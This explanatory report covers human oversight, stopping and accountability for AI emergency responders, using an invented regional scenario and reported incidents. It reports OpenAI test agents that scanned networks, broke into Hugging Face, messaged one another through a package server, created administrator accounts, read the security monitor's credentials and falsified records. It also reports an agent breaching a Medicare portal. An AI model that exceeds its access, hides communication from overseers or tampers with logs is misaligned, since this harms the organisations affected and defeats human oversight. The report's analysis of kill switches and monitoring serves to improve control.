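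A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from a handful of participants, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In a real emergency, many things fail visibly at once, which should keep staff alert. However, a technician may still miss the responder's own errors, because a server the responder isolated by mistake looks much like one it isolated correctly.

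Neither experiment involved an emergency or people trained for one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people supervise AI in real settings is only beginning. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a more encouraging finding from an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks, so they may be supervising differently rather than neglecting the job. But a programmer usually loses little by interrupting her own agent.

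### Fewer decisions for the supervisor

Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it submits. They may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, as well as for safety reasons, but they appear to read plans more carefully than commands. In an emergency, a duty manager could reasonably approve or reject one plan to isolate the record servers, with a limit on how many may go offline together, but she could not review 400 separate commands as carefully.

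*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, because they cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. Where agents work across several organisations, it makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent along the whole chain. In the region, this would prevent the hospital group, the power company and the cloud provider from each watching only its own machines.

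The Consensus also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This saves effort but runs into Bainbridge's problem, because a long run of good performance also makes supervisors inattentive and unpractised. A hospital that grants its responder more freedom after a good year would need to schedule more drills.

A rule that requires human oversight does not ensure that anyone can provide it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey by Green (2022) of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the required oversight, and that such policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. For an emergency responder, a drill with deliberate errors would be a better test of oversight than the wording of a policy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*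 (2026) sets a useful standard for such a drill by requiring that people be able both to find unwanted behaviour and to react to it effectively.

### Stopping a thousand hosts

An operator who cannot correct a system may still be able to stop it. Suppose an agent system runs on 1,000 hosts and each host stops on command with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is p^1000.

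| Chance that one host stops | Chance that all 1,000 stop | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 0.01 |

A command that works 999 times in 1,000 on a single machine will therefore usually leave at least one of 1,000 machines running. This is a minor problem if the remaining machine has no network access, but if it can start new workers, it may restore the whole system.

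Repeating the command helps if the failures are random. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, each host has a one-in-a-million chance of still running after two attempts, and the chance that all 1,000 stop is about 99.9%. But if a host didn't respond to the first command because its control software had crashed, it won't respond to the second either.

Hosts are also prone to correlated failure, since they may share control software, a network connection or a login service. For example, a stop command might work on every host 999 times in 1,000 but, because of a shared flaw, fail on all of them the other time. An operator can send someone to unplug a single host that fails to stop, but to stop a thousand she needs a second method that does not depend on the same software, such as cutting their power or network from outside.

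Even a stop command that works perfectly will miss some machines if the inventory is incomplete, because the command goes only to the hosts on the list. If the list contains 990 of the 1,000 hosts, the other ten keep running while the screen shows complete success. The inventory also has to cover anything that could let the system start again, including saved copies of the model, scheduled jobs, and the accounts and credentials that agents have created.

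A system can be set up to lose powers automatically, without receiving a command. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes rules for military agents that exchange status reports with their operator at fixed intervals. An agent that misses an exchange may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. This limits what the agent can do while the connection is broken, but it could also take powers away from a regional responder when the network fails and the hospital most needs the responder's help.

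Sahoo also proposes testing control during normal operation. Operators would send small, harmless corrections that agents cannot distinguish from routine orders, and check whether behaviour changes. A score tracks the quality of human control and equals the lowest of six measures, including the share of agents that respond and behave consistently. Taking the minimum is sensible, because good communication with the agents does not make up for their ignoring corrections. But the thresholds suit small groups better than large ones. In a group of 1,000 agents, 199 could be unresponsive and the share, 0.801, would still fall within the range for normal operation. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission of eight drones and has not tested it in practice.

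### When stopping causes harm

Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Some processes have to be stabilised instead. Her example is an aircraft in flight, and a power grid or a hospital's record system is similar. She said an operator may have time to work out what is happening when a failure takes several minutes to develop, but a failure that develops in a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide that response and failure would be unacceptable.

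"Stop" can also mean different things. Suppose the responder has started a generator in the city to take 40 megawatts off an overloaded power line. If the operator freezes the responder, it issues no further commands and the generator keeps running. If she reverses its actions, the generator shuts down and the overload returns. If she cuts power to the computers that run the responder, the result depends on what the generator does when it stops receiving instructions. The power company has to decide what stopping the responder should do to each piece of equipment before an emergency, because an operator in a hurry will use whichever stop control she has.

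Freezing is often the safest first step, but it doesn't help if the grid needs continuous adjustment. Someone else then has to take over, with the fading skills and missing situation awareness that Bainbridge described. Sahoo's scheme tries to make the handover less abrupt by removing powers in stages. As control gets worse, agents first lose the right to take irreversible actions, then need explicit authorisation for each step, and finally fall back on predefined safe behaviour. Each agent also has an "irreversibility budget". Every action has a score for how hard it is to undo, and when the agent's total reaches the limit, it must pause until a person authorises more. An agent might reconnect servers all night without reaching the limit, but reach it after a few decisions to divert ambulances.

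The hospital also has to be able to function without the responder. If nurses have printed medication lists and the power company has staff who can run the grid by hand, a manager can order a stop without causing unacceptable harm. Without these backups, she may be right not to press the stop button even if it works perfectly.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents

OpenAI had none of these difficulties in July 2026. The agents were taking a test, so stopping them would have endangered nobody. It still took the company more than three weeks to stop them after its monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks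 before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several missed signals. Another came about a month earlier, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

OpenAI had a second chance to stop the agents on 5 July, when it found that they had gained administrator-level control of the package server, which had crashed. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents, and tests resumed on 7 July. Detection had therefore worked at least twice before the intrusion of 11 to 13 July, but the people who received the information did not conclude that they should stop the agents.

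Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data. OpenAI staff connected the intrusion to the company's test runs only after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about agents attacking its internal systems. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI system responding to an emergency would have the same weakness if it had access to its own alarm system. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and containment need several independent controls.

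On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had found OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. Both companies could then see that they were probably investigating the same incident. That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

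By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of research models. On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family receiving a small amount of traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI did not report any harm from this checkpoint. But the company had full control of its own computers and still overlooked a running model for six days during a company-wide response. Three organisations sharing a responder across a region would find it harder to keep a complete list of running models.

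### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. In its August report, OpenAI said it was also working on a system to terminate a test automatically if nobody answers within a short time, and on tools to halt tests of a given kind across the company.

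The rule makes stopping the default. On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. Under the rule, to continue the run, they would have needed proof that the alert was false, and they could hardly have had that after tracing it to real activity. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

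The rule depends on how severely the monitors rate an alert and how honestly staff investigate it. If nearly every page is a false alarm, staff may learn to clear them as quickly as Anthropic's testers approved commands. A record of how often staff pause and how many alerts they wrongly dismiss would show whether this is happening.

An automatic stop is also easier to justify for a test than for a service. Pausing a test delays some research, but a crisis-response system that shuts down because nobody answered an alert could cut a hospital's electricity. The hospital could instead set the system to block risky new actions and call in more staff when an alert goes unanswered, while leaving equipment already running at its current settings.

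### Plans for losing control

Few organisations have such a plan for an AI system that escapes control. Somani and colleagues' study for RAND found that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to handle escalation as a danger grows. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough. The researchers recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments protect employees who report dangers and consider making incident reporting mandatory.

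In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that the right response depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, calls for circuit breakers. These are automatic interruptions that operators install in advance and can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately resists, the response should escalate in steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, electricity supplies.

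The distinction makes sense in principle but may be hard to apply in the first hour. The July agents were trying to get test results and had no evident aim of escaping human control, yet they got around restrictions at two companies. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap. He also separates containing a system from removing the threat, because a contained system may resume its activity once operators lift the restrictions. The region would therefore need to find every remaining copy before reconnecting the network.

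Stronger measures to stop an AI system soon become extremely destructive. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He also cites a 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer of technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide. The options include using specialised AI tools, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a huge area. The last two would also disable much of what emergency services need to respond. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power beforehand, since leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the public to survive it.

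*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments find gaps in their preparations by collecting widely varied scenarios and asking what they would have to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers today, who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown? Most governments instead rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked ones. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

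The researchers defined 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. Raters first judge whether a capability applies to a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. Containing deployed systems ranked first when they counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome.

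Mengesha and colleagues rated some loss-of-control scenarios as needing as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of those 12 works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only 54% of the time (0.95^12). To raise that to 90%, each capability would have to work about 99.1% of the time. They call their ratings illustrative, and a larger panel might find more substitutes. If the pattern holds, though, a government would gain little from perfecting its detection of runaway systems unless some agency also had the legal power to switch them off.

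## Who answers for what the system does?

No court can fine or imprison an AI system, so people and organisations have to answer for the harm it does in an emergency. Usually several contributed, and each may have had sensible reasons for what they did. Asking who is responsible also mixes up four questions that can have different answers: who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who must explain it, and who pays.

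### One death in the region

Suppose the cloud operator sends out a faulty software update that makes files on North's record servers unreadable. The power company runs the AI responder under the organisations' agreement. The responder mistakes the fault for malware and announces that it will isolate the servers in two minutes. The duty supervisor, who could veto this, is on the phone about a substation. Without a medication list, a nurse at North gives a patient a drug he is allergic to, and he dies. A public authority had approved the arrangement a year earlier.

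| | Part in causing the death | Chance to prevent it | What they must explain | Whether they pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built a model that confuses bad updates with malware | Months of testing | How the model reached its diagnosis | Possibly, if the product was defective |
| Cloud operator | Sent out the bad update | A trial on a few machines | What the update changed | Possibly, within the limits of its contracts |
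| Power company | Let the responder act on two minutes' silence | An approval rule for hospital records | Why it chose a veto rule | Possibly, if it was negligent |
| Public authority | Approved the arrangement | A requirement for printed backups | Why it gave approval | Possibly, unless a law protects it |
| Duty supervisor | Did not object | Two minutes, during another call | What she saw and did | Rarely, since employers usually pay for staff mistakes |

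The patient would probably have lived if any one of the five had acted differently, so causation alone does not settle who should answer for the death. The supervisor was closest to the death in time but had by far the least opportunity to prevent it.

### Finding the cause

Investigators first have to establish whether an AI system was involved. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages within days. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then said on television that an unnamed contact in the technology industry blamed AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), the contact's theory was that AI tools that fix their own code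 were overwhelming systems designed for slower changes.

The investigations found ordinary faults. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that a technician installed a router on a faulty fibre-optic line in El Dorado, Arkansas. The router set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

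Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email failure to a hidden Windows defect that appeared only under heavy load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that about 14% of capacity was offline for maintenance, which would leave each remaining server with roughly 16% more work. Automated software, with no AI involved, then made the emergency worse by moving traffic from failing servers to healthy ones, which also failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were not responding.

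Early denials of AI involvement were weak evidence. On 14 November, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), but investigators had not yet found the root cause. His December account is stronger because it describes a sequence of events that can be explained without AI. It is still preliminary, and both the FAA and Microsoft were explaining failures of their own systems.

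In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the technology executive T.J. Marlin says it is statistically improbable that so many critical systems would fail together by pure coincidence. That depends on how often such systems normally fail. If large American organisations together averaged two such failures a week, each independent of the others, the chance of six or more in a given week would be about 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 58%. If they averaged one a week, the yearly chance would be about 3%. Without the true rate, six outages are little evidence for or against a common cause.

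Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI plays a more indirect role by finding security flaws so quickly that organisations rush to patch them all at once and strain old systems. The two detailed accounts don't fit this well, because Microsoft's faulty change began rolling out in July and the FAA's contractor had first tried to install the router in October. The other organisations have explained less, so Warner could be right about some of them. If he is, the people to question would be the managers who decided how fast to patch.

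### The responsibility gap

Once investigators know the cause, they can ask whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that perhaps nobody does with some AI systems. On the usual view, people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker cannot foresee what it will do, and its operator may not be able to either.

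Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a robot chooses to attack surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned that it could choose bad targets. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not pick the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

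Both arguments conclude too quickly that a system is unpredictable because its individual errors are. Suppose the region's responder misdiagnoses 1% of alarms and handles 500 a year. Nobody can predict which alarms it will get wrong, but the probability that it gets at least one wrong is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. An owner who switches it on knows to expect about five mistakes a year, and so can be at fault for not having printed medication lists ready.

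The gap is more plausible when a system does a kind of thing that careful people had no reason to expect. A responder might start trading ambulance bookings for electricity with another company's agent. People choose to deploy a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, but they make the same choice with most new technology and do not always deserve blame for the result. Even then, the gap concerns only blame, and the power company can still explain what happened and compensate the family.

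### Many organisations, one failure

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contributed to an outcome. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials shape a government decision that outsiders struggle to identify anyone responsible for it. Thompson proposed asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally.

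The November ground stop involved several organizations but no AI. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made one of them, replied that the two can work together if the contractor integrates them properly. Cisco also blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the outage. The maker of the other router said its product had performed as the contractor configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the outage the contractor's error but acknowledged to senators that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

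Several of these accounts could be true together, and Thompson's approach allows for that because one person's blame doesn't shrink when another person also deserves some. But the approach requires a good deal of knowledge about what each person did and knew. An AI responder adds a developer, the system's training data and perhaps several interacting models to an already long list of people and things to examine.

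### Blaming the nearest person

In such disputes, people may blame whoever touched the controls last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control.

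An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Elish's idea is therefore a reason to look as carefully at the people who designed the operator's job as at the operator, who may still be at fault.

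The same applies to the technician in Arkansas. Bedford told Congress that the technician had trouble configuring the router and "ultimately forced it through." If so, the technician may deserve some blame. But one technician at a remote site should not be able to disrupt radar across the country, and Bedford acknowledged that the episode exposed a flaw in the network's design.

A fair inquiry would ask whether the region's duty supervisor had the information, time and authority to stop the isolation. She had the authority but very little information or time. People often miss an agent's errors even when they have time to check, so a two-minute chance to veto the isolation during another call gave her little real control over it.

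### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

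The responder meets the tracking condition only if it would behave differently when the reasons change. Engineers could test this by telling it that the nurses have not printed the medication lists yet. If it isolates the record servers just as quickly, it is not tracking a reason that matters to the hospital. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a fast system could meet both.

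Naming someone on an organisation chart is not enough to satisfy tracing. The duty supervisor would not satisfy it if she had never learned that the model confuses bad updates with malware, whereas an engineer who had studied the model's test results and set its action limits might. Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The power company has reason to isolate the servers early and the hospital has reason to wait, and the theory has no rule for deciding whose reasons should prevail.

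### Gaps that organisations create

Critics of the responsibility gap reply that people create it when they decide how to deploy a system. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a version of this argument about software companies in which agents write code, automated checks test part of it and a person approves the result. This process works while there are few decisions, but as the agents produce more, nobody understands the changes any longer, including the person who approves them. According to the paper, adding automated checks makes this worse because they let through even more changes for a person to approve.

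The region's duty supervisor would be in the same position if she had to approve hundreds of isolation commands one by one. The paper recommends making people responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system. A named manager at the power company could then answer for every isolation the responder carries out within its limits, and the supervisor would answer only for how she handled its requests for help.

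The reply works best where one organisation controls the deployment. Three organisations can each make a defensible decision and still leave nobody in charge of how those decisions combine. They can also impose risks on a party that had no say, such as South, which receives North's ambulances but never signed the agreement. Better contracts among the three would not by themselves give South anyone to hold to account.

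### Explaining the Medicare breach

Someone can answer for a system's actions only after the people affected learn of them. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards, and the portal had a weakness that let outsiders run commands on its server without a password.

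Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

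| Period | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 | OpenAI, and Services Australia if it had detected the intrusion |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Services Australia |

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better before it told anyone, and had learned that it is better to share partial information than to wait. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. In an emergency, a notice that arrived after 29 days would be useless to a hospital that needs to know which of its records an agent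 has changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that they could currently decide whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to make reporting mandatory. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. This would close part of Matthias's gap, because a company could no longer defend itself just by saying that it had not intended what the agent did.

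OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news article, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they never decided whether one took place.

### What an inquiry needs

To explain the death at North, investigators would need to know what the responder detected, what it concluded, which commands it sent and who had allowed it to send them. Establishing who allowed the commands requires dated records of who set each action limit, who approved each change and who was on duty. Without these records, every organisation can say that another made the decision.

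Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had falsified some records, so a system's own log is not enough to establish what it did. The region's servers and switches should separately log the commands they receive, in storage that the responder cannot write to. Investigators can then compare those logs with what the responder reported.

Engineers can also make later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and even a small change in the data produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint can include the previous fingerprint:

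fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing entry 50 also changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the public authority receives a copy of the latest fingerprint every minute, it can detect tampering with earlier entries. This check cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, so investigators still need the machines' own logs.

They also need the system as it was that night, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, its stored notes and the data it received. A manager who restarts a server to restore patient records may erase what was in its memory. The organisations can recover their systems without losing evidence if software automatically copies the relevant data before each major action. Rerunning the model shows how often it makes the same mistake, but cannot prove why the model acted as it did that night, because models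 often answer the same prompt differently.

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the most serious agent incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says they would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a shorter initial one to establish basic facts. METR does this kind of work itself, but the Medicare case supports its argument, because outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's search of its own data.

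Access to even an ordinary log can be disputed. After the ground stop, Duffy complained that L3Harris would not hand over its network logs. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters the day after the outage. Both may be right if the FAA could look at the logs but not keep a copy. The region's contracts should therefore give an inquiry its own copy.

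### Who pays

A family can receive compensation even when nobody deserves blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial later update can bring them under the new rules. EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date, and their laws can differ on some details, such as how far a developer can argue that no one could have known of the defect.

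The patient's family would have to prove that the responder was defective, that the patient suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely.

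The directive also deals with harm caused by several parties better than theories of blame do. If the developer and the cloud operator both supplied defective software that contributed to the death, the family can claim the full amount from either. A company that pays €900,000 can then try to recover a share from the other, and the family doesn't have to wait for them to resolve that dispute.

But much of the harm in a regional emergency falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. North cannot use it to recover the cost of its ruined servers, nor South the cost of its overtime, so both would depend on contracts and national law. The power company's choice of a veto rule is not a product defect either, so the family would have to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive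 to make such claims against users of AI systems easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Courts will also have to decide what counts as a defect when every option harms someone. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A responder that correctly isolates a server to prevent a blackout may still leave one patient without his records. It is unclear whether that patient was entitled to expect the system to put him first.

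### Legal protection in an emergency

Many countries limit liability for actions taken in emergencies. In Germany, someone who steps in to avert an imminent danger to another person is liable only for harm caused intentionally or through gross negligence. In the United States, the Stafford Act protects the federal government from claims over discretionary decisions by its agencies and employees during disaster relief. Legislators wrote such rules for human decisions, and it is unclear how far they cover automated ones.

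A federal agency could argue that its decision to use an AI responder was discretionary, and that the legal protection for discretionary decisions therefore covers everything the responder does. A claimant could reply that software is not an employee, and that a misread sensor is a technical error that involves no policy choice. Both arguments are reasonable, and an organisation would be unwise to rely on either before courts have ruled.

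The protections exist because people who must decide within minutes make mistakes that they would avoid with more time, and because fear of lawsuits might stop them from helping. These reasons suggest protecting the duty supervisor, but not the developer who had months to test the responder or the managers who chose a two-minute veto a year before the emergency.

The organisations could also agree in advance that one of them, or a shared insurance fund, will compensate injured patients at once, and that they will divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The agreement would need to cover patients at South, who bear some of the risk but have no contract to rely on.

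## How could emergency control become permanent or cause a catastrophe?

Emergency control could cause a catastrophe if one mistake reaches every machine at once, or if automated responders trigger each other in a runaway reaction. Ordinary software has already caused large accidents in both ways. Emergency control could become permanent if the system or the people who command it keep the emergency going, or if everyone else loses the ability to manage without it. The case for this second risk rests more on argument and the history of human rulers.

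### One error on every host

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made a program deep inside the operating system try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. This crashed the program and Windows itself, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The outage still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world.

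CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them by hand and delete a file. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take over two million hours. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

An attempted repair can also spread an error. In the days before 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. When the market opened, a reused setting activated an old function on that server, which began sending unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this caused them to run the old function too. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million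 shares and lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

An AI responder could cause the same kind of accident in four steps:

1. The responder writes a new rule for recognising malware, and the rule also matches a harmless program.
2. Every host receives the rule within seconds.
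3. Each host isolates itself because it runs the harmless program.
4. The correction cannot reach the hosts because they are offline.

This assumes that the hosts share software, that they all apply the rule before anyone notices the error, and that nobody can reverse it remotely. The second assumption is the weakest, because a rule can be released in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for problems, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases. But staging is harder to justify in an emergency. If the number of infected machines doubles every five minutes, it quadruples during a ten-minute trial. An operator will therefore be tempted to skip the trial when the responder is most likely to face something unfamiliar.

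Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could make fewer errors than people and still do more harm, if it runs connected systems in which one failure brings down everything. Suppose a hospital group's technicians make 50 mistakes a year, each of which takes one server offline. An AI responder that makes only one mistake in ten years, but one that takes down all 1,000 servers, causes an average of 100 server failures a year. Those failures also happen on the same day, leaving no spare servers.

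Dung and Mai argue that the protection layered safeguards provide depends on how correlated their failures are, so adding layers may not help much either. For example, a second AI model that checks the responder's commands adds little protection if it learned from the same data and also mistakes the harmless program for malware.

### Responders that provoke each other

Automated systems can cause a disaster even when each one follows its rules. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' report, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders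 traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, during the day and recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes. The recovery began after an exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Some economists think the regulators gave too much weight to the fund's program. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. Still, few people dispute that the automated traders amplified the fall by reacting to each other.

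These three accidents are good evidence that shared software and fast feedback are dangerous, and an AI responder would have both. We can't infer from them whether an AI system would hide a mistake or try to keep its powers, because none of them involved a strategic AI system. CrowdStrike's software and Knight's servers carried out fixed instructions, and the programs in the flash crash were far simpler than an agent that plans.

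In the invented region, South might install its own responder to protect itself from North's network. The regional responder closes a connection to South as a precaution. South's responder has no explanation for the lost connection, treats it as an attack and closes some others. Suppose that the regional responder closes an average of 1.5 connections for each one that South closes, and South's responder closes 0.8 for each one that the region closes. Every full round of reactions then multiplies the number of closures by

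1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

If a round takes ten seconds, a single closed connection grows to about 1,000 closures per round in a little over six minutes. If South's responder reacted half as strongly, the multiplier would be 0.6 and the disturbance would die out. A small change in one organisation's settings can therefore decide whether the region has a brief fault or a communications blackout, and neither organisation can see the danger by examining its own responder alone.

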